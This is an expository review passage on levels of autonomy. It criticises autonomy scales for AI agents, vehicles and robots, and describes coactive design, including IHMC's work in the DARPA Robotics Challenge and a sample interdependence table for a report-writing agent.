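The Board's report prompted Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”*, to set out a fuller criticism. They listed seven mistaken beliefs:

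1. Autonomy is a single quantity.
2. Levels of autonomy are a sound scientific basis for development roadmaps.
3. Autonomy is a component that engineers can add to a machine.
4. "Autonomous" systems really are autonomous.
5. Full autonomy removes the need for people and machines to work together.
6. Machines simply replace or multiply human effort.
7. Full autonomy is possible and always desirable.

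A thermostat illustrates why they consider "autonomous system" a misnomer. It works without supervision in a house but would fail outdoors in Antarctica, so its independence depends as much on the task and setting as on the device. In *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement*, Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues (2018) also dispute the belief that automation simply replaces human work. They point out that it gives operators new tasks, such as monitoring the machine and coordinating with it, rather than leaving them with fewer.

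To show that autonomy is not a single quantity, Bradshaw and colleagues separate two everyday meanings of the word. Self-sufficiency is a machine's ability to do a task without help. Self-directedness is its freedom from outside control while it does the task. NASA's early Mars rovers were more self-sufficient than self-directed. They were capable of acting alone in ways that NASA rarely permitted, because a failure would have been so costly. Instead, a large team of engineers directed them in detail.

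| | Low self-sufficiency | High self-sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| **High self-directedness** | Over-trust: the machine is freer than its abilities justify | People may not understand what the machine is doing |
| **Low self-directedness** | Burden: people must do or direct most of the work | Under-reliance: people prevent the machine from using its abilities |

Bradshaw and colleagues want designers to raise both quantities together. Even then, a machine that works well is hard to work with if it doesn't show what it is doing, why, or when it will finish.

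Their diagram omits the consequences of a mistake. NASA limited the rovers' autonomy because of those consequences, since nobody could go to Mars to repair one. Close control of a capable machine may be the right choice, rather than an error of "under-reliance," when a single failure would end the mission. For the same reason, a company may sensibly require a coding agent to get approval before deploying repairs to its billing software, even if the agent has never deployed a bad one.

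Several scales for AI agents, including those of Morris and colleagues and of Feng and colleagues, already separate the two quantities. ExxonMobil's rule that an agent's permissions may not exceed its abilities directly guards against over-trust, though it allows under-reliance. By contrast, Wang and colleagues' measure of autonomy covers only self-sufficiency.

Separating capability from autonomy corrects only part of the mistake, because autonomy itself has more than one dimension. An agent may be free to choose its method but not its goal, or to edit a program but not to deploy it.

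### Seven objections to levels

Bradshaw and colleagues gave seven further reasons for distrusting levels in particular. They wrote ten years before the first agent scale, so the verdicts in this table are not theirs.

| Objection | Best answer in the agent scales of 2023 to 2025 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Levels treat different kinds of work as equivalent | The user roles distinguish planning, acting and controlling | Partly met |
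| Levels are not consistently ordered | Separate grades for capability and autonomy | Partly met |
| Levels ignore context | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade the environment | Partly met |
| Levels encourage oversimplified thinking | The AI Agent Index gives ranges | Stands |
| Levels do not deal with teamwork | Two scales include a collaborator | Stands |
| Levels are not centred on people | The user roles describe what the user does | Mostly met |
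| Levels give designers too little guidance | Feng and colleagues list controls and suitable uses | Partly met |

**Different kinds of work.** A scale that counts how much the machine does treats reasoning, deciding, acting and coordinating as amounts of the same thing. It suggests that a machine can take over some of the work and leave the rest unchanged. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy grades can be read this way, since they rise with the share of tasks the system does. The user-role scheme is better because each role brings new work for the user, such as learning what to delegate. But it assumes that planning and acting pass to the agent in a fixed order. A programmer who writes a detailed plan for a repair and then lets the agent carry it out without approvals is an operator while planning and an observer while the agent works.

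Bradshaw and colleagues complain that it is often unclear which of two actions is "higher". A separate capability grade does not solve this, although it does show when a machine is low on self-sufficiency and high on self-directedness, a combination they also note. On the Hugging Face scale, a model that writes and runs one short script before stopping gets four stars, while a model that works for hours with ready-made tools, deciding after each step whether to continue, gets three. The user-role scheme has a similar difficulty. Suppose one coding agent keeps asking for advice but deploys its repairs without approval, while another never asks for advice but needs approval to deploy. The second agent would rank higher under the scheme, but a company worried about its customers' bills might consider it less autonomous.

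Bradshaw and colleagues argue that nobody can automate a function well without understanding the task, the goals and the circumstances. The user-role scheme and the Hugging Face table leave out the environment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's grades and Cihon and colleagues' code checks record what an agent can reach, but not the conditions under which it works well. A coding agent might be reliable on ordinary invoices but unreliable on refunds in a foreign currency, and neither would show this. Feng and colleagues' proposed certificates come closer to capturing these conditions, because each would be tied to one environment.

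Bradshaw and colleagues argue that levels encourage oversimplified thinking. For example, levels lead people to imagine work as a sequence of steps when much of it happens simultaneously. The collaborator role addresses this example because the user and agent work in parallel. The broader criticism still applies, because even a range of levels does not show how often people use each level or for what work. Every classification leaves something out, so the harm depends on whether people who use the levels remember what is missing.

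**Teamwork.** Bradshaw and colleagues say that good teamwork involves supporting the other members as well as dividing up the duties. DeepMind's scale and the user-role scheme each confine collaboration to a single "collaborator" level in the middle, but people and agents depend on each other at other levels too. For example, an approver needs a request that explains what a command will do, and the agent needs an answer from someone who has understood the request. None of the scales records these needs, which are the starting point for interdependence analysis.

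**People at the centre.** The Defense Science Board similarly complained that studies of levels paid too much attention to the computer. Naming the levels after the user and listing what the user controls is a good but incomplete answer, because Bradshaw and colleagues also want machines that people can observe and understand. An observer-level agent must have activity logs, but the level doesn't require that a person be able to follow them.

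The agent scales help a developer choose a level but are less useful once the developer starts building. For example, an agent is at the approver level whether its permission requests clearly describe a command's effects or show only cryptic code, even though the user can judge only the clear requests.

### Was the scale ever meant to guide design?

Sheridan replied to the complaint about guidance in 2018, saying the scale was never meant to be "a prescription for designing automation", a remark quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Unsafe At Any Level*. He also doubted that anyone could provide such a prescription, arguing in a passage that appears in EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* that a science of function allocation "may be an unachievable objective" and that designing large systems would remain mostly a matter of experience,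 art, and trial and error.

This defence of the 1978 report is fair, since the report should not be blamed for failing at something it was not meant to do. The Defense Science Board agreed that later users had misread the levels. But anyone who makes this defence grants the objection itself, which still applies to people who now use levels to plan products, sort agents by risk or issue certificates.

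Other researchers still see a use for levels in design. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argues that simplifying some parts of the model and elaborating others can address some doubts about its usefulness. Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, proposes a more limited use for levels at the concept stage, where a team uses them to list the possible ways of dividing the work and to estimate the consequences. The team then uses other methods, such as coactive design, to work out the details and test prototypes.

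Kaber's version is the most convincing defence because it claims so little for the scale. Even if the ten levels were in the wrong order, the list might show a team that has considered only "ask first" and "don't ask" for its coding agent that there is another option, in which the agent acts unless a person vetoes the action within a set time.

Engineers do not always find even this much use in it. Jamieson and Skraaning describe a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling, where a speaker said that a technical group had been reviewing two ten-level scales over five or six meetings. He asked whether anyone present found the idea useful, and nobody said yes. One workshop is weak evidence, but these engineers had a real design problem and had given levels a serious try. Jamieson and Skraaning also reject the argument that researchers should keep levels until something better comes along, because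 they think keeping a poor concept makes it harder to find a better one.

### A level for each kind of action

A company can assign levels to classes of action rather than to a whole system, as Ghanem (2026) does in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a framework for software security. At L0 a person does the work, and at L1 the machine gives advice. At L2 the machine acts once a person approves. At L3 it acts within limits a person has set beforehand, while someone can veto or stop it, and at L4 people hear about its actions afterwards or not at all.

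The highest level permitted for an action depends on how much harm a mistake would do, how quickly somebody could undo it, whether there is time for a competent person to review the action, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could influence the inputs. Ghanem considers reversibility the most important of these. A second AI model counts as an independent check only if tests show that it doesn't tend to miss the same errors as the model it checks.

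| Action | Highest level | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Bombarding a program with odd inputs to find faults | L4 | The test environment is isolated |
| Deploying a patch that an AI wrote | L3 | Fixed tests and automatic rollback exist; otherwise L2 |
| Changing the code that handles logins or encryption | L2 | A person forms a judgment before seeing the AI's reasoning |
| Changing what the software is supposed to do | None | People decide, though a machine may write a draft |

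A coding agent could do three of these things in one afternoon, each at a different level, without contradiction. The framework therefore addresses the Defense Science Board's complaint about assigning one level per system. It also addresses much of the objection about context, since the same patch is at L3 or L2 depending on whether the company can reverse it. It offers more guidance than the earlier agent scales because it derives the level from the action's properties.

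The rule still needs work. An action that could do great harm, cannot be checked independently, and leaves time for a review meets the conditions for both L1 and L2, and Ghanem does not specify which prevails. Each company also has to decide what counts as "high" harm.

A more serious limitation is that actions that are safe separately can be dangerous in combination. An agent allowed to read customer records and send requests to outside websites can leak the records, even if each permission looks reasonable alone. Someone has to examine the permissions together, because a list of levels does not show how they combine. This is a version of the complaint that levels leave out how parts of a job affect one another.

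### High control and high automation

Shneiderman's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* replaces the single scale with two axes, human control and automation, so a designer can aim for high levels of both.

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Bicycle, piano | Surgical robot |
| **Low human control** | Mousetrap, land mine | Airbag, pacemaker |

Shneiderman recommends combining high human control with high automation for complex, poorly understood tasks in changing conditions, but not for every device. An airbag has to inflate before anybody could approve it, and people play the piano because they enjoy doing it themselves. The dangers lie at the extremes, and *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) calls them over-automation and over-control. Boeing's designers over-automated the 737 MAX by giving it an automatic flight-control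 system that depended on a single sensor, leaving the system out of the manual, and not training pilots to override it. A train driver with too much control can take a curve too fast, which automatic speed limits prevent.

Human control and automation can hardly both be high for a single decision, because if the software decides whether to deploy a repair, the programmer does not. They can both be high across a whole job if the person and the machine handle different decisions. With a surgical robot, the surgeon chooses where to cut and the machine makes the movement more precise. Similarly, a programmer can require that no customer's bill change, inspect the result and undo any part of it, while a coding agent does all the writing and testing. Shneiderman's proposal is therefore compatible with using the 1978 scale for a single decision, but counts against using it for a whole job.

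*Human-controllable AI* (2025) draws the same diagram with "AI autonomy" in place of automation, and recommends high autonomy with high human control. If autonomy means working without the user's involvement, the new label makes this combination close to a contradiction. It makes sense only if people exercise their control in advance, by setting limits, or hold it in reserve. Control held in reserve has to be usable. In the paper's own example, trading algorithms can upset a market before any trader has time to react, so the trader's authority to stop them is of little use.

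Shneiderman gives no unit for human control, so two assessors could score the same agent very differently. One might give a coding agent a high score for human control because its user must approve every command. The other might give it a low score because most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command.

The Mars rovers also show that Shneiderman's two axes differ from those of Bradshaw and colleagues. The rovers were highly self-sufficient, but engineers on Earth did much of the work the rovers could have done, so they would sit at high human control and low automation on Shneiderman's diagram. An adequate description needs at least three quantities: what the machine can do, what it actually does, and how much people control it.

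### What a level leaves out

Even with more axes, dividing each one into levels means treating everything within a level as alike. Miller objected to this division itself in the 2018 debate about levels. By Kaber's summary of the argument, levels can show some links between automation and human performance, but they omit details that matter for designing the interaction.

Miller's example was an ordinary email filter, which might delete obvious junk before the user sees it, put doubtful messages in a folder for the user to check, and change its behaviour whenever the user rescues one. A single level misdescribes this arrangement, and Miller argued that separate levels for each stage of each component would too. Miller accepted that dividing a continuum can be productive when it removes distracting detail. But researchers don't yet know enough about how people and automation interact to tell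 which details are distracting, so they need better models before they can develop a good set of levels.

The argument needs some adjustment for software agents, because many of their controls are discrete, such as whether an agent pauses before it deploys. But even a few discrete settings can be combined in many ways. In Yan's experiment, each of four kinds of action could be set to "allow", "ask" or "never", which gives 3⁴ = 81 possible policies. Ten kinds of action would give 59,049. Of the 81 policies, 65 contain at least one "ask" and would make the user an approver in the user-role scheme, whether the agent must ask before every action or before only one kind.

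A company has to set its agent's permissions without waiting for a complete theory, and it may reasonably use "approver" as shorthand, but anyone judging the risk needs the policy itself.

### The same complaints about driving levels

The driving levels have been in public use since 2014, and Erik Stayton and Jack Stilgoe, writing in Technology and Society, describe several ways people have misused them. People treat the levels as a ladder with level 5 at the top, although engineers have found that level 3 may be harder to build than level 4 because it relies on a person who has stopped watching the road. Waymo's minivans on public roads in Arizona and slow shuttles on separate tracks at Heathrow Airport are both called level 4, though they have little in common. Companies also call test cars with a safety driver level 4, but the standard's definitions put a car no higher than level 3 if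 it needs that driver to stay safe.

The standard's rules about features and operating conditions address some of this misuse, and in 2018 SAE International added that the levels are "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that the numbers name categories and do not rank them. Stayton and Stilgoe reply that people do not understand numbers this way, and that the misuse continued. The agent scales, whose definitions are less detailed than SAE's, could be misused in the same way. An advertisement that promises "level 5" may omit the careful wording of the standard or paper that defines it.

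*Unsafe At Any Level*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM by researchers who study automation in aviation and the military, calls the division of work at level 2 "leftover allocation". Engineers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to people, whether or not people can do it. Research since the 1950s has shown that people cannot watch a reliable machine attentively for long. The article therefore argues that fatal crashes at level 2, including one that killed a Tesla driver in California in March 2018, were foreseeable and are symptoms of a failed system of levels.

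The evidence against making drivers constantly supervise a car that steers itself for hours is much stronger than the evidence against calling that arrangement level 2. The car would be just as hard to supervise without the label, but the label made the driver's remaining duties look like a complete and workable role. The approver role for AI agents carries a similar risk, since a scheme can define it clearly without showing that people can perform it.

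Sheridan also took part in this dispute, and his approach was to repair the driving scale. In *A critique of the SAE conditional driving automation definition*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2018) worked out the best way for a car to ask its driver to take over. They concluded that a level 3 system designed this way no longer fits the standard's description of level 3, and that the scale is missing at least one important level. The user-role scheme similarly lacks a level for the veto. Adding one would fix that omission but would not supply the missing information about context.

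Numbered levels have worked better on railways. Passenger trains have four grades of automation, and London's Victoria Line has run automatically since 1968. Stayton and Stilgoe attribute this success to tightly controlled surroundings, where everyone knows what the trains can and cannot do. A level that doesn't describe operating conditions omits little useful information when those conditions hardly vary. The same is true for a coding agent confined to a disposable copy of the billing software.

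## Coactive design as an alternative to levels

Some of the researchers who object to levels have proposed an alternative called coactive design. Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw, Paul Feltovich and their colleagues, many of them at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), developed it mainly on robots. Designers who use it first ask how the person and the machine will depend on each other while they work, rather than how much to automate, as they would with levels. The answer helps them see what is worth automating.

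In 2011 Johnson and colleagues described how drone engineers first had to make a drone self-sufficient enough to fly steadily and follow a route, and then had to decide what to let it do alone. Interdependence became the main problem only when the engineers wanted several drones to work with their operators as a team. Coactive design therefore still requires capable machines, since a drone that can't fly steadily can't help a team.

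### What a duet requires

In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) distinguish hard dependencies from soft ones. A dependency is hard when one party lacks something the job requires, such as a skill, knowledge or enough battery life. It is soft when help is optional but makes the work faster or more reliable, as when a colleague mentions that it has started to rain. Interdependence is the set of relationships the parties use to manage both kinds. The researchers suspect, from their own observations, that great teams differ from good ones mostly in how they handle soft dependencies.

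Meeting one dependency often creates another. A blind person who relies on a guide dog needs a way to tell the dog where to go. A programmer whose coding agent searches thousands of files no longer has to read them, but needs to know which ones the agent skipped.

The linguist Herbert Clark compared playing a solo with playing a duet to show that joint work makes extra demands. A pianist may play the same notes in both, but a duet also requires hearing the partner, anticipating the partner's next entry and influencing the shared tempo. Johnson and colleagues group such demands under three requirements.

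| Requirement | Definition | In a duet | With a coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observability | Each party can perceive and interpret what matters about the other's status and knowledge | Hearing the other player | The programmer can see that a test still fails |
| Predictability | Each party can rely on the other's actions when planning its own | Knowing when the other player will come in | The agent always announces a deployment before starting it |
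| Directability | Each party can influence what the other does | Slowing down so that the other player follows | The programmer can tell the agent to leave one file alone |

The requirements apply in both directions. An agent may need to influence its user, for instance by warning that a requested change will break the invoices. Designers should aim for enough of each quality to support the relationships they have chosen, because too much information can be as big a problem as too little.

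### Planning a robot's footsteps

Johnson and colleagues tried the method in a competition in which an operator remotely controlled a simulated humanoid robot called Atlas. In one task, Atlas had to walk up to a hose, pick it up and attach it to a spigot. The organisers imposed a network delay of at least half a second.

The designers first split the job into parts and list the capacities each part requires, meaning what someone must know, sense, decide or do. They then list the ways of assigning roles. Here, either the robot performs and the operator helps, or the operator performs and the robot helps. Next they give each party a colour for each capacity, and the colours mean different things for performers and helpers.

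| Colour | Performer | Helper |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it | Could make it more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with complete reliability | Could make it more reliable |
| Orange | Can do some of it, but not enough | Has to help, because the performer falls short |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

Johnson and colleagues published a table for picking up the hose. The next table covers the walk towards it, assuming rough ground. It is a reconstruction from their article and the team's final report, the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition's *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC)* (2017), so the colours are inferences, especially in the two middle rows.

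| Capacity | Robot performs | Operator helps | Operator performs | Robot helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the hose | Red | Orange | Green | Red |
| Plan the footsteps | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
| Judge whether each step is safe | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
| Take the steps and keep balance | Yellow | Red | Red | Orange |

The robot could not recognise a hose, but the operator could spot one at a glance in the video. The robot had to keep its own balance, because a person who sees it tilt half a second late can do little to keep it upright. Both could contribute to planning a path. The robot could generate one and fit each footstep to a laser map of the ground, but it planned only along straight lines, so an operator might have to choose a way around an obstacle.

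The designers can now trace routes through the table. Every route starts with the operator finding the hose and ends with the robot walking. Either the operator or the robot can lead on each of the two middle rows, which gives four routes, not counting those where the other party helps. In the competition, the operator left the robot mostly alone on flat, open ground and became more involved on difficult terrain, without having to switch modes.

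The team used the red cells to decide where to spend its time. Since no operator could compensate for a bad walking algorithm, the engineers worked hard to make the algorithm reliable. They did not try to automate hose recognition, because they expected it to be less reliable than the operator.

The yellow and orange cells determine what the interface must show and accept. The operator knows where the hose is and has to tell the robot, so the team added a virtual hose that the operator could drag onto the image of the real one. The robot used the virtual hose's position to plan where to stand. When the robot's estimate of its own position was slightly off, the virtual hose drifted away from the real one on the screen, so the operator could see the error and correct it by dragging the virtual hose back. Operators made 34 such adjustments over five runs.

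The operator needs to see the robot's planned footsteps before the robot takes them. The interface drew the steps on the map and coloured them by how dangerous they seemed. A ring at the end of the path let the operator move the destination or turn the robot to face another way. According to the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, a later version let the operator pause the robot, correct a misplaced footstep and then resume the walk.

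### The same robot on the ten-level list

Four levels of the ten-level list could plausibly describe the walk.

| Level | Applied to the walk | What the designer still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The robot offers a few paths | What the operator must see to compare them |
| 4 | The robot suggests one path | Whether the operator can change part of it |
| 5 | The robot walks the path if the operator approves | Whether the operator can pause it halfway and correct a step |
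| 8 | The robot walks, and reports only if asked | What would make the operator ask before the robot falls |

Two robots at level 5 could be very different to work with. If an operator sees one bad step in a path of twenty, one robot's interface might only let the operator approve or reject the whole path, while the other's lets the operator move the bad step and approve the rest. A level also doesn't show that the operator can't help with balance or that the robot can't find the hose, although these facts limit which levels are possible. For example, the robot could work at level 8 while crossing open ground, but not for the whole errand.

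Unlike the colours, the ten-level list records who has the authority to decide. A coding agent that deploys software reliably would get green for deployment, even if the company wants a programmer to approve each deployment. Johnson and colleagues count permissions and prohibitions among the reasons for interdependence, but their colours rate only ability. A team would have to write its approval rules separately, and "level 5 for deployments" is a compact way to write one.

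### Evidence from the Robotics Challenge

The competition was part of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, which the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held to encourage the development of robots for disaster response. IHMC entered all three phases.

| Phase | Tasks and conditions | IHMC's result |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual challenge, 2013 | Three tasks in simulation, each in five versions; delay of at least half a second | First of 26 teams, with 52 of 60 points |
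| Trials, 2013 | Eight tasks with a real robot; the connection sometimes slowed down | Second |
| Finals, 2015 | Eight tasks in one hour, with power on board; degraded connection | Second of 23 teams; all eight tasks in 50 minutes 26 seconds |

In the Finals, robots had to drive a vehicle, get out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut a wall, do a surprise task, cross or clear rubble, and climb stairs. *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Krotkov, Hackett and colleagues, 2017) explains that DARPA deliberately degraded the link between robots and operators to encourage supervised autonomy. During parts of the Trials, the link carried only 100 kilobits per second with a half-second delay, according to *Communications of the ACM*. Teams still improved between the two events. Only three scored more than half the points at the Trials, while ten did at the much harder Finals, according to Robohub's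 *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy*.

In the virtual phase, IHMC chose to use more bandwidth, and accept a penalty, to keep the operator involved. The penalty was small. IHMC's bandwidth score was 95, while the best among the top nine teams was 99. For the Finals, tighter limits on the connection and on time led the team to automate more, including some of the work of locating objects. This is consistent with the method, since operators are less able to help when they can see less.

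The virtual phase is the fairest comparison between teams because they all controlled the same simulated robot. IHMC was well ahead of the second team, which scored 39. Both teams' robots fell 12 times, so IHMC did not win by falling less often. Johnson and colleagues attribute IHMC's score to recovering from trouble. In their example from the driving task, the car left the road, the robot was jostled out of position, and its automatic routine for engaging reverse failed. The operator could see why and engaged reverse another way.

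But no comparable team competed without using coactive design, so one cannot tell from the ranking how much the method contributed compared with everything else the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) did well. The team practised several times a day before the Finals, and a co-pilot read out a checklist based on earlier mistakes. IHMC itself says a major reason for its success was the design of its software, which allowed one tool to fail without bringing down the robot. Boston Engineering (2022), whose evaluators watched teams at the Trials and the Finals, found that success depended on technique, training, and simulating actions before carrying them out.

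Other teams reached similar designs. Carnegie Mellon's Tartan Rescue, which came third in the Finals, used much the same division of work as IHMC, according to The Robot Report. *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, collected reports from many teams and found that operators generally wanted to control their robots at several levels of detail and to switch quickly between them. This supports designing for interdependence but makes it less clear that doing so requires a special method. Johnson and colleagues concede that "a creative designer could have developed these without Coactive Design", but argue that the method makes such results repeatable.

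More independent evidence comes from *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Norton, Ober and colleagues, 2017), which correlated how 20 of the 23 teams controlled their robots with how well they performed. A balance between the operator's capabilities and the robot's was one of the characteristics associated with better performance. This agrees with the central idea of coactive design, but because the evidence is a correlation across 20 teams, differences in funding or experience could explain both the balance and the performance.

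The most informative evidence may come from IHMC's own team. The engineers tried to automate grasping and lifting the hose with a script that replayed a successful attempt. It failed often because the robot couldn't check its own grasp and the operator had no chance to. They then had the script run one step at a time and show each step in advance. This still fell short because an operator who saw a mistake coming could only abort and write a new script. In the third version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step.

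The team used 50 of these scripts in the five hose runs of the virtual challenge. Half ran without intervention. Eight failed to achieve their purpose, and the operator recovered each time. Because the task and the team stayed the same across the three versions, comparing them is closer to a controlled comparison than the rankings are. However, Johnson and colleagues give no success rates for the first two versions, and the team had more practice by the time it built the third.

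Operators gave 99% of their arm commands by moving a virtual arm on the screen and the other 1% by controlling individual joints. Without joint control, they would have failed three of the five hose runs. A developer who removed controls from an agent because few people used them could prevent the same kind of recovery.

Keeping people involved leaves room for operator error. All six of the top teams in the Finals had a major operator error that led to a fall, a long delay, a reset or a failed task, according to Atkeson and colleagues. On the first day, IHMC's robot fell from cinder blocks because the operators didn't realise they needed to select the settings for a steep step down. An interdependence table could have exposed this weakness and led the designers to add a warning from the robot, but only if someone had listed the choice of settings as a capacity. Johnson, Shrewsbury and colleagues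 (2017), in *Team IHMC's Lessons Learned from the DARPA Robotics Challenge*, acknowledge that the schedule limited experimentation, so nobody knows how well the method would have done in a proper trial.

### A table for an agent that writes a report

The same analysis could help someone design a language-model agent that researches and writes a report, such as the report on generative AI and the US economy that Feng and colleagues used to explain their user roles. The table below is this reference's own example. In it, the agent calculates and writes well but knows nothing about its user beyond the request, and the user knows some economics. For brevity, the table covers only the arrangement in which the agent performs the task and the user helps.

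| Capacity | Agent performs | User helps | What the interface must show | What it must accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know what the report is for | Orange | Orange | How the agent has understood the request | Corrections before the search begins |
| Find the relevant studies | Yellow | Yellow | Which sources the agent could not open | Copies that the user can obtain |
| Judge whether a study supports a claim | Yellow | Yellow | The passage behind each claim | Rejection of a source, and changes to every conclusion based on it |
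| Choose a price index for adjusting wages | Yellow | Yellow | The choice, and whether another index would change the result | A different index |
| Run the calculations | Green | Red | Nothing during the run | Nothing during the run |
| Write the text | Green | Green | The draft | Direct edits |

At level 3 of the user-role scheme, the consultant level, the agent leads and the user gives advice. An agent with only a chat window and a pause button could meet that description. Its user could object to a source but might never learn that the agent had failed to open the three best ones. The user might also not know that the choice of index mattered, and so would not comment on it. The table makes it a requirement that the user be able to learn both things.

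The third row also makes more specific a question that Feng and colleagues left open about what an agent should do when one correction forces many others. To rework everything based on a rejected source, the agent has to record which conclusions used that source. A designer can build and test such a record, but would not know from the level alone that it was needed, because a user in the consultant role can comment on a source whether or not the agent can trace its effects.

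The user's colours in the table depend on the interface. If the agent displays only a title and a link, a busy user has little chance of judging whether the study supports the claim, so the yellow in the third row is effectively red. Similarly, IHMC's operator could see the hose only after the team had built a video display. Johnson and colleagues therefore expect the table to change as the design develops.

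### Costs and open-ended work

Filling in the table takes much more work than choosing a level. With six capacities and two possible performers for each, there are 2⁶ = 64 ways to divide the report, before considering who helps. Most make no sense, but the designers still have to rule them out. Each new feature can create or remove dependencies elsewhere, so they have to recheck the table after every change, including a change of model.

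The time spent on the analysis can be recovered during development. IHMC had nine months to prepare for the virtual challenge, and Johnson and colleagues write that the analysis saved time by showing which difficult problems the engineers could leave to the operator. But the analysis doesn't determine the solution. Johnson and colleagues expect inventing suitable mechanisms to remain "more of an art than a science", so two teams with identical tables could build very different products.

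The main drawback of coactive design for a buyer or regulator is that it gives no single label. A company comparing two coding agents would have to read two long tables, each covering only the tasks its developer analysed. A regulator could instead require particular features, such as an agent disclosing every source it failed to open. Such a rule would be easier to check than an overall level, but the regulator would need a different list of features for each kind of work.

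Coactive design also uses an ordered scale. It rates a performer's ability as green, yellow, orange or red, and yellow covers both an agent that is right 99% of the time and one that is right 60% of the time. But each rating applies to a single capacity in a known setting, where simplifying does less harm than it does for a whole agent. A table for a language model, whose reliability can vary with the subject, might still be almost entirely yellow. The designers would then need measured error rates to decide where a person's help is worth the interruption.

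Open-ended work is harder to break down. The Robotics Challenge teams knew they would face a hose, a valve and a car, though not the details of each run. A general-purpose agent may get a request its designers never imagined. The designers can still analyse activities that recur in most requests, such as searching, calculating, editing files and sending messages, and provide general controls for pausing, correcting and undoing. IHMC's recovery of the car shows that such controls can help with events nobody planned for.

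Some dependencies, though, appear only during the work. No designer could list every choice like that of the price index, so the agent would have to notice such choices and point them out. It could draft an interdependence table with its plan and let the user correct it, but an agent that overlooks a choice while working may well overlook it in the table too. To that extent, the method has the same limit as the approver level, where the agent must recognise which actions are consequential.

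A search found no work from 2025 or 2026 that applied interdependence analysis to language-model agents. The closest recent use of its ideas is in *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023), from SafeTeam, a project on AI-based assistants for aviation. It includes observability, predictability and directability among its terms and urges designers to consider coordination between people and assistants as early as possible. Whether the method would improve a coding or research agent is therefore untested. A developer could test this by giving two teams the same model and deadline, having only one team use interdependence tables, and comparing how many planted errors users catch and correct in each product.
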